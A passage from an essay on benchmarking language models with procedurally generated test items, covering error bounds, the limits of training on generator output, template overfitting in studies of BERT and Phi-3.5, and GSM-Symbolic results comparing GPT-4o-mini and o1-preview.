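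The regions also have to be small. Suppose the generator is perfect, the model is wrong on 20% of items, and there is only one region. If one real item and one generated item are drawn at random, the model gets exactly one of them right 32% of the time, so the lower bound on the real error is −12%, which is uninformative. The bound becomes useful when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong within each region. Estimating $d_i$ also takes real items with correct labels, so the theory reduces the amount of real data needed but still requires some.

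### Training on the generator

Developers can train on a generator as easily as they can test on it. If they do, fresh test items keep a model from relying on memorised answers, unless the generator has so few distinct items that they repeat. But the model can still learn the templates' wording, the usual number of steps and the sampler's statistical cues. BERT, for example, did well on unseen logic problems only when they came from the same sampler as its training problems.

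Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated arithmetic problems with one extra clause, using 50 templates that weren't in the test. Its score rose slightly on other problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. This shows that gains on one version of a generator may not extend even to a slightly harder version, though a test of one model doesn't show that training on generated problems generally fails to transfer.

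Bean and colleagues note that, even without such training, repeated use of a benchmark can favour methods that happen to suit it. New items from the same templates do little to prevent this, because the methods suit the templates too.

These problems matter less when researchers use a generator to find out what causes a model's errors. Adding two clauses to GSM-Symbolic's problems separated GPT-4o-mini from o1-preview by almost 22 points, when the original questions had put them 1 point apart. The exact labels make it unlikely that wrong answer keys caused the gap, and the 50 versions of each problem reduce the noise. The extra clauses could still have made the arithmetic harder as well as the reasoning, which a version with a calculator could check. (Even this harder test was nearly saturated for o1-preview, at 94.0% in 2024.)

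To support a claim about a general ability, a test needs items that training data from the generator could not have prepared the model for. Holding out individual items isn't enough, but a developer can hold out whole templates, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, or a whole sampler, and keep some of them private so that nobody else trains on them. Real tasks are still necessary, because templates by the same designer may share the same omissions. A few hundred real items give a less precise estimate than a generator can, but they can reveal a large drop in performance that a million more generated items would miss.
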